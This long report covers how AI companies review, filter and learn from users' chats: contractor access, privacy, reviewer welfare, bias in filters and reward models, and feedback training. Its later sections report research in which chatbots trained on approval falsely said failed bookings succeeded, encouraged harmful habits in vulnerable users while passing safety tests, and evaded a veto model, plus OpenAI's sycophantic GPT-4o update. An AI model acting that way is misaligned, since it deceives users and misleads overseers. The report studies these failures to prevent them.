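Miranda (2026) describes the procedure in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*. A contractor reads a user's prompt and briefly summarizes what the user seems to want. The contractor then assesses four answers to the prompt, marks at least three passages in each, and explains what is good or bad about them. Answers receive a score from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). The guidelines list too many emojis as a typical fault.

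These ratings can correct faults that users' own ratings may encourage. Cox saw documents in which contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Users may like flattery, but a contractor who has first written down what the user needed has a better basis for giving a flattering answer a low score. Scoring four answers also produces up to six pairs that a reward model could learn from.

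The contractors did not see usernames, but according to Constantin, they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes revealed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that about 65% of individual memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But a summary is riskier than a single memory because it combines clues.

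OpenAI said it removed personal information with Privacy Filter before contractors saw the prompts, and acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. Some will be identifiers the filter misses, which is common when the text gives no clue to what a detail is. Others fall outside the categories it covers. The public version, for example, doesn't cover health information, so it would leave "I missed my insulin because of you" unchanged even if it worked perfectly.

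### What OpenAI had told users

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after 404 Media published its article.

OpenAI's help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* states that authorised staff and outside service providers may access users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Copies of the page from June and August 2026 already included this paragraph. The page also advises users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Miranda therefore went too far in writing that OpenAI had never explicitly disclosed the practice.

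But the disclosure was easy to miss. In August, a separate page on how OpenAI uses conversations for training gave instructions for opting out but did not mention human readers. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox, "I don’t think [users] would imagine some contractor somewhere [...] is analyzing the conversations."

OpenAI says that opting out of training also stops staff and contractors from reading chats to improve its models. Opting out doesn't stop them from reading chats for the other three purposes. It is unclear from OpenAI's help pages whether contractors may read a conversation that a user has rated after opting out.

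Two days after the 404 Media report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations. They say "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

OpenAI will probably reuse its defence from an earlier, separate privacy case. It argued there that the plaintiff had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which say that prompts may be disclosed to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). However, a user could accept disclosure to "third parties", picturing a company that hosts data, without expecting anyone there to read the chats. South Korea's regulator rejected a similar argument in the Lee Luda case, but American courts will apply different law. In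 the EU, users' agreement to the terms wouldn't settle the matter, because OpenAI has a separate duty to inform them.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review conversations to improve its models. Constantin adds that this applies to users who have the training setting turned on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review.

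Google notifies Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. These users are therefore better informed than OpenAI's were, but they can't withdraw a chat once someone has reviewed it.

The evidence about Meta is weaker. TechRadar's *5 things businesses and users should remember when using AI chatbots* says that Meta's contractors sometimes see unredacted health information, financial records and identifying details. The writer runs a company that sells redaction software and cites only "recent reports". The claim is plausible given what Meta acknowledges about its training data, but the article doesn't say how often this happens.

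### Reviewers' pay and welfare

Reviewers who label abusive text for a filter have to read it. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. The labels were for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and four of them told *Time* that the work had scarred them mentally.

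There is more evidence from social media, where moderators do similar work. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts. They were suing Meta and its contractor, so they may have been in worse health than moderators in general, and they had watched videos as well as read text. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed a wider group and found that moderators who were more often exposed to distressing material reported more psychological distress. The survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but the result is what one would expect if it did.

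Better targeting exposes reviewers to more harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, a reviewer who reads 200 random ones in a day sees about two harmful messages. If all 200 come from a filter with 32% precision, the reviewer sees about 64. Companies can reduce the strain by mixing in harmless items, limiting each person's time on the worst categories, letting people decline those categories, and paying for counselling. These measures cost money, but they probably also improve the labels, because tired or distressed reviewers who have to meet a quota are likely to make more mistakes.

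### Limiting what reviewers see

Human review helps protect future users from bad data, but it lets strangers read current users' conversations. A company can reduce this exposure, though doing so usually makes the review somewhat worse.

Redacting messages before reviewers see them helps most with names, addresses and account numbers. Showing reviewers less context helps with the identifying clues that redaction leaves behind. A reviewer checking a message for slurs doesn't need the user's memory summary, and often doesn't need the rest of the chat. But a reviewer rating a personalised answer needs to know something about the user to tell whether it suits them, and a question such as "How many would it take?" may be impossible to judge without the messages around it.

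For some tasks, reviewers can rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, or to prompts from volunteers who agreed to let people read them, instead of reading real chats. These prompts may be tidier than what most users type, so the ratings could apply less well to ordinary conversations. An audit for poisoned data requires real chats because it checks what users actually submitted.

Aggregated analysis lets staff study conversations without reading them. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and omits personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see a description of each group. Clio hides groups that come from too few accounts, since these could identify someone. The method works well for finding out what people ask about or noticing a surge of similar messages from many accounts. It is poorly suited to finding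 poisoned documents that all come from one account, because Clio would hide that group too.

Access logs record who opened which conversation. OpenAI says it logs all access to users' content, limits access to people who need it for their work, and requires them to be trained in privacy and security. A company can use these logs to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour, or to trace a leak. Logging doesn't reduce users' exposure when a contractor reads a chat as part of the job, as in Project Lily.

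OpenAI has also announced a more drastic plan, to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team. If OpenAI applied this to all chats, contractors could no longer rate them or audit them for poisoning. The company would need volunteers to share their conversations, and would have to check that the volunteers' requests resembled those of other users.

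## Checking filters and feedback for bias

A company can redact, filter and review its users' messages carefully and still produce a chatbot that serves some groups worse than others. Bias can enter through the feedback, if some groups rate answers more often than others, or through the filters, if they remove more of one group's harmless messages. The updated model may also repeat stereotypes that no filter caught. The company needs to check the feedback, the filters and the updated model separately, because balanced ratings don't make a filter fair, and even a fair filter can miss a stereotype that thousands of users express politely.

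### Who gives feedback

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

User ratings can bias what a chatbot learns if the people who rate differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. These differences were modest, and most demographic groups gave similar kinds of feedback. But the researchers recruited partly through AI forums, and over three quarters of respondents were under 35, so the survey is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

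A skewed group of raters does little harm on questions where nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou used a language model to infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena. Twenty-one broad preferences, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89% of the specific preferences the model identified, though the conversations leaned towards technical subjects. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that most demographic groups ranked models' persuasiveness almost identically, but right-leaning raters were a notable exception.

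People disagree more about values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, and those answers ranged widely.

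*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people differed substantially over whether they preferred answers reflecting traditional or secular values. But when researchers sampled several answers from the same model, average coverage of traditional values was only 15%. If a chatbot shows users two answers and neither is the kind they want, the company can't learn that from their choice.

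### Reweighting the ratings

If a company knows which groups its raters belong to, it can give more weight to ratings from groups that rate too rarely. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, but they supply 800 of every 1,000 ratings. If 60% of the younger raters and 20% of the older ones prefer a chatty answer to a plain one, the chatty answer wins without weighting, with 480 + 40 = 520 of 1,000 votes.

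Each rating's weight is the group's share of users divided by its share of ratings:

| | Share of users | Share of ratings | Weight | Prefer chatty | Weighted votes for chatty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 35 | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 480 of 800 | 300 |
| 35 and over | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 40 of 200 | 100 |

The weighted total is 400 out of 1,000, and the plain answer wins.

Reweighting has drawbacks. The 1,000 weighted ratings are only about as informative as 640 ratings from an evenly balanced group, because so much depends on 200 people. A troll who poses as an older user also gets four times the influence of one who poses as a younger user. The weights can't help if older people who rate answers have different tastes from older people who don't.

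Collecting more ratings from the same few people doesn't solve the problem either. If $m$ users give $n$ ratings each, the variance of the average rating is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much one user's ratings vary and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ how much users differ from one another. More ratings per user shrink only the first term. If both variances are 1, ten ratings from each of 100 users give a variance of 0.011, while one rating from each of 1,000 users gives 0.002. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved that a similar limit applies to reward models: with a fixed number of raters, some error can remain however many examples each of them supplies.

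Small groups therefore need to be recruited deliberately. The HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare models, with separate samples by age, ethnicity and politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed part of this data. In that part, the largest ethnic group still cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392, so estimates for the smallest group are roughly three times as uncertain as those for the largest.

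Even if ratings were perfectly representative, a reward model that learns one answer for everybody could still disappoint many users. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which users split 51% to 49%, where such a model will disappoint nearly half of them every time. They propose adapting the reward model to each user, which requires keeping a record of that user's preferences.

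### Whose messages the filters remove

The basic check on a filter is to calculate its false positive rate separately for each group's harmless messages and compare the results.

Suppose two groups each send 10,000 harmless messages, and the filter wrongly removes 200 (2%) from the first group and 600 (6%) from the second. If the second group instead sent only 5% of all the harmless messages, the overall rate would be 2.2%, and a company that looked only at that rate would see almost nothing wrong.

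The gap widens if the company judges whole conversations or users by their flagged messages. In the BlenderBot 3 research, a conversation counted as adversarial if a classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which means at least two in a conversation of 20. If the mistakes are independent, a group with a 2% false positive rate would have 6% of its harmless 20-message conversations classed as adversarial, while a group with a 6% rate would have 34%.

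Much of the research on such gaps concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that tweets in this dialect were more likely than others to be labelled offensive. A classifier trained on such labels also learns the annotators' prejudice.

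Some filters still have this problem. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 4,616 prompts for image generators, had a language model rewrite each in five other varieties of English, and ran them through several filters. The table shows two of these filters, OpenAI's moderation API and a small open classifier called NSFW-T.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's filter |
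|---|---:|---:|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's filter flagged no more than about 0.3% of the harmless prompts in any variety, so comparing false positive rates would not reveal a problem. But it missed more of the harmful prompts in dialect, so if it screened training data, slightly more abuse would get through in Jamaican English than in standard English. A company would notice this only if it also compared recall, the share of harmful prompts the filter catches.

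The filters weren't simply reacting to unfamiliar text. Kim and colleagues added typos to the standard prompts until, by a numerical measure of meaning, they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

Filters can also penalise messages *about* a group, whoever writes them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On one test set, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless. A filter that relies on identity words will flag harmless remarks that mention a group and miss hatred expressed through hints or coded language instead of slurs. Across the services, both errors affected content related to LGBTQ people.

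Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the group named in neutral sentences and compared the scores to isolate the effect of the words themselves. A company can run the same test on its own filter in an afternoon. If "My Muslim neighbour lent me a ladder" scores higher than "My Christian neighbour lent me a ladder", changing that one word caused the difference.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in newer filters, tested on sentences from web pages. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. The researchers used only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and some were harmful, so these aren't false positive rates. But two annotators who judged a sample of 500 sentences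 would have kept 91% of those the newer filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which filters disagreed, so that figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general.

A filter's accuracy can vary as much with language as with dialect. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) cites findings that safety filters flag too much harmless German text, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter misses more personal data in most other languages than in English.

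### Reward models and dialect

A filter selects the messages a chatbot learns from, and a reward model scores answers to guide which ones it learns to give. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, first in mainstream English and then in a rule-based translation into African American English. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the translated pairs. One model correctly gave a refusal the higher score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but gave the higher score to an answer containing a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

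All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions higher than the translations, even when the user's message was in African American English. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to steer people away from their own dialect, although some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

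The preference for mainstream English was much less clear in tweets and transcribed speech from real people. Six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the original result may therefore reflect awkward translations. But the texts from real people came without prompts, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts.

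Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models and found small dialect preferences that changed direction with the task. On average, the models favoured standard English in questions about algorithms and African American English in logic and planning. In one family of models, further training reversed the preference. A company would have to test its own reward model on the tasks its users bring, and repeat the test after each retraining, because a fixed bonus for dialect can't correct a preference that changes direction.

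### Why correcting one error rate can worsen another

The obvious way to reduce a high false positive rate is to raise the threshold for the affected group. Here is what that might do, with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless messages removed, of 10,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Harmful messages caught, of 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

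The higher threshold treats group B's harmless messages fairly but lets through three times as many of its harmful ones. If people in group B mostly talk about or to one another, they may be harmed most by what the model learns from those messages.

Hartmann and colleagues used a standard called equality of odds, which requires the false positive rate and recall to be equal across groups. A filter that meets this standard can still have unequal precision. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful in the first group and 4% in the second, and the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% for both. In the first group it flags 80 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones, for a precision of 29%. In the second it flags 320 harmful messages and 192 harmless ones, for a precision of 63%. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against a user in the first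 group. Equal precision would require different error rates, so unless the filter is perfect, the company has to choose which inequality to accept.

For training data, false positive rates and recall matter more than precision, because they determine what the model learns about each group. Precision matters more if the company uses flags to penalise individual users.

Unlike moving a threshold, better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different mixtures of prompts. When it was trained only on standard English, its false positive rates for dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference fell below 0.2 points. It is encouraging that such a small share was enough, but the same language model wrote the dialect examples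 for both training and testing, so real speech would probably be harder for the classifier.

### Testing what the model says about groups

Lee Luda's discriminatory remarks came from its stored messages, but a model that composes its own replies can learn similar biases in training. BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests for these biases with sets of related questions. An item in its style might begin: "A 22-year-old and a 78-year-old were both trying to book an appointment online. Who had trouble with the website?" The model can choose either person or the correct answer, that there isn't enough information.

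Another version adds the missing facts, such as that the 22-year-old had to ask for help, to test whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer when the evidence contradicts it. Each version also comes with the opposite question, "Who found it easy?" A model that always picks the second person mentioned will give a stereotyped answer to one question and the reverse to the other, so asking both helps distinguish answers based on word order from answers based on stereotypes.

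For questions without enough information, BBQ's bias score is

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named a person}}}-1\right)$$

Suppose a model correctly declines to choose on 900 of 1,000 such questions and gives 80 stereotyped answers and 20 that go against the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After an update, it declines on only 700 and gives 180 stereotyped answers and 120 that go against the stereotype. Its score is still 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, although the number of stereotyped answers has more than doubled. A company should therefore compare the counts as well as the score.

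BBQ uses American stereotypes and multiple-choice questions, so a model may do well on it and still stereotype people when writing a story or a job reference. Its questions also name the groups involved, so it may miss bias that appears when a group isn't named. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt mentioned race, but harshly judged people who wrote in African American English. The contrast was especially strong in models trained on human feedback, which suggests that this training changed how they described named groups without removing the underlying association.

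Tests in dialect can catch this and show whether the chatbot is less useful to some people. Yang tested models on an existing set of reasoning questions, each written in both standard and African American English. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored lower on the African American English versions. In nine smaller open models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random typos and other distortions, or translation into another language, lowered it by at most 1.2.

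To find out how user data changed a model, a company can ask it the same questions, with the same settings, before and after the update. Because updates usually change several things at once, the company ideally also trains a third version with everything in the update except the user data. It needs to separate the results by group, since an improvement for a large group can hide a decline for a small one.

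It also helps to count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose stereotyped answers rise from 300 to 330 out of 1,000. If 50 answers became stereotyped and 20 stopped being so, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a thousand times. If 250 became stereotyped and 220 stopped being so, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. This is McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used to compare filters' decisions on matched prompts.

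### Measuring bias without collecting sensitive data

A company needs to know who belongs to which group before it can reweight data or calculate error rates by group. Asking every user about race, religion or sexuality would create the kind of record that privacy safeguards are meant to avoid, and EU law treats this information as special category data. But a company that knows nothing about its users' groups can't tell whether its filters discriminate. It can learn more in three ways without recording these traits for every user.

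**Volunteer panels.** The participants in PRISM gave informed consent, described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and could decline to answer. Kirk and colleagues linked the answers to pseudonymous IDs. Paying 1,500 people £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each would cost roughly £16,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company. But paid volunteers aren't ordinary users. PRISM's participants all spoke English, were recruited through one website, and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

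**Inferred dialect.** Software can estimate how closely a message resembles African American English without knowing who wrote it. Mire and colleagues used such a classifier to show that the dialect is rare in the data used to train reward models. Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, because many Black Americans don't write in African American English. A label that lets someone guess a user's race may still be sensitive, so the company should keep only the totals. Mistakes in inferring dialect also make bias look smaller. If a filter's false positive rates are actually 2% for one group and 6% for the other, and a fifth of the messages in each inferred group belong to the other group, the measured rates will be 2.8% and 5.2%.

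Synthetic pairs, such as the matched prompts of Kim and colleagues, require no user data, and a company can rerun them after every update. However, they can sound unnatural. In the study by Mire and colleagues, linguistics students who spoke African American English rated one translation method 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Reward models favoured mainstream English in the translated pairs but not consistently in human writing, a difference that tests on translated pairs alone would have missed. A company that relies on synthetic pairs therefore still needs some text from consenting speakers of the dialect to check them against.

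## Approval from honest users and the testing of updates

Suppose the Mill Road clinic's chatbot tries to book an appointment, gets an error from the booking system, and tells the user that everything is arranged. The user writes "Thank you so much!" and presses thumbs-up. The rating contains no personal data or abuse and comes from an honest user with a good record, so it could pass every check described so far. Training on it would teach the chatbot to hide failed bookings.

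Honest users can approve of bad answers. They like being told they are right, and they thank an assistant for trying even when it found nothing. Often they can't see the error, or its consequences appear only after they have rated the answer. Even so, some of their feedback contains information that developers would struggle to get elsewhere.

### What models learn from corrections

Kleine Buening and colleagues achieved their gains from users' follow-up messages by training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. When they repeated the training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 49.3 to 50.7, about half the earlier gain. Its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

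Their method tolerates messy data. If someone asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message hardly changes the probabilities that the method compares, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Training a model to imitate the chatbot's replies worked much worse. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way on the selected conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

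Peng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with their reward model, which had learned from real users' reactions. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with this reward model and to 60.4 with a conventional one. They also found that the same amount of feedback produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many users, which gives ordinary users an advantage over a small team of paid raters.

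The case for user feedback goes further in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to hard questions and had a language model plant an error in each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback explaining the fix. The researchers ran a similar test with complaints from real conversations:

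| Model | Planted errors fixed, no feedback | Planted errors fixed, with feedback | Real complaints resolved, no feedback | Real complaints resolved, with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

Even feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, helped a little. In a smaller test, it raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%.

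Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback solved the problem. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors but only 34% of cases with real errors. Models were worst at judging the errors they couldn't fix unaided. The researchers think this explains why Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback less useful, since that team also relied on a model to compare answers.

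The figures for real complaints are rough, because the automatic check of whether a revision had resolved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators on those complaints (a kappa of 0.24), though it agreed well on planted errors (0.81). The experiment also measured how well models revise an answer, not what they learn from training on feedback.

Much of this evidence concerns complaints and corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded all positive feedback. Peng and colleagues found negative feedback in 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages and positive feedback in only 1%. The rest expressed no opinion of the answer. A correction often identifies the mistake, which gives a company something to check that praise rarely provides.

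### Training a model to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to maximise users' approval. They simulated the users with language models, partly because experiments on real people might have been unethical. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

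In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who scored its replies. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and started again with the new version. They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats about problems such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the harmful habit |
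| Making a booking with a tool that always fails | Say that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats, so the researchers made most users independent-minded and only a few easily led. The chatbot saw a description of each user's history and character, similar to the notes in a chatbot's memory. When only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

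The other 98% of users didn't protect the vulnerable ones, because the chatbot could treat the two groups differently. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, 20 of them vulnerable, and harmful replies raise approval among those 20 from 50% to 90%. Overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, so a company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. With 2% vulnerable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on those tests, which could give a company false confidence.

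The researchers also tried a veto, using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. They gave it a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm with a low cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of removing them. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked reliably in every setting.

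The veto model failed in two ways. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model often failed to recognise this as harmful. In the therapy and political chats, it recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce such replies from the borderline ones that the veto model let through.

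Human raters might have noticed more of the subtle steering, but they would probably have struggled with the borderline replies, since each could look acceptable by itself.

These experiments show what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

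### Thanks for failed work

*Learning through Discernment* describes 127 simulated deployments of very small models, some lasting a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks and simulated users reacted. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as good. The main question was who should judge the attempts.

In most of the experiments, the model shopped for a user who knew whether the purchase was right. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. In a year-long test, models that judged themselves with the help of the user's comments finished with an average score of 5.

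The researcher then built a separate filter to read users' reactions. Its second version mistakenly gave the top score to a conversation in which a user asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. After learning from one to three such messages on the first night, the models in three of five deployments almost stopped buying anything.

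The third version checks whether the user gave a clear verdict on the result and, if so, whether it was favourable. The model learns from a reaction only if the filter's confidence in both answers is high.

| User's reaction | Clear verdict? | Score out of 100 | What happens |
|---|---|---:|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Yes | 100 | The model trains on the attempt |
| "Ok, that works" | Yes | 80 | The attempt counts half |
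| "I said size 9" | Yes | 20 | The model tries again |
| "Thank you so much for trying!" | No | None | The model learns nothing |
| Silence | No | None | The model learns nothing |

On recorded reactions, this version wrongly classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous one. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researcher had added warm thanks for failed attempts to this version's training after seeing the earlier collapse. This version also missed more real approval, identifying 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

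After two weeks, four of the five deployments with the new filter scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Too few examples may have caused the decline, but the experiments didn't establish this.

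The filter was much less effective when users couldn't see the outcome. In a customer-service test, the model had to change records in a database that the customer never saw. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights, and called the result perfect even though the model had failed. The filter correctly classified this as sincere approval, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. Classifying reactions more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the model had failed.

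Over 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the larger of the two models went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%. Models of the same size that trained only on verified successes also declined, to 13%, so misleading thanks from customers explain only part of the fall. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where success fell from 25% to 2% with training on customers' reactions and rose from 28% to 35% with training on verified successes. Each figure averages only three deployments.

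Across 97 two-week shopping deployments, the final score tended to be lower when a larger share of the training examples were failures. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from.

The first night is better evidence because the models began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 shopping deployments with a separate filter learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

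A large chatbot trained on millions of conversations wouldn't depend so heavily on one night's examples, and these small models were mostly learning to complete a purchase. But with a model of any size, users may approve a response when they can't see its outcome. In the clinic's case, the company should check that the appointment exists before it counts the thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

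OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-documented case of user approval contributing to a fault in a widely used chatbot. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

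An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two answers to a user's business plan receive these scores:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total, ratings count 20% | Total, ratings count 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest criticism | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training favours criticism when user ratings count for 20% of the total, but flattery when they count for 40%. This happens even though every user rates honestly and the main signal still scores criticism higher.

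OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, comparing versions among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

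The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to maximize. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

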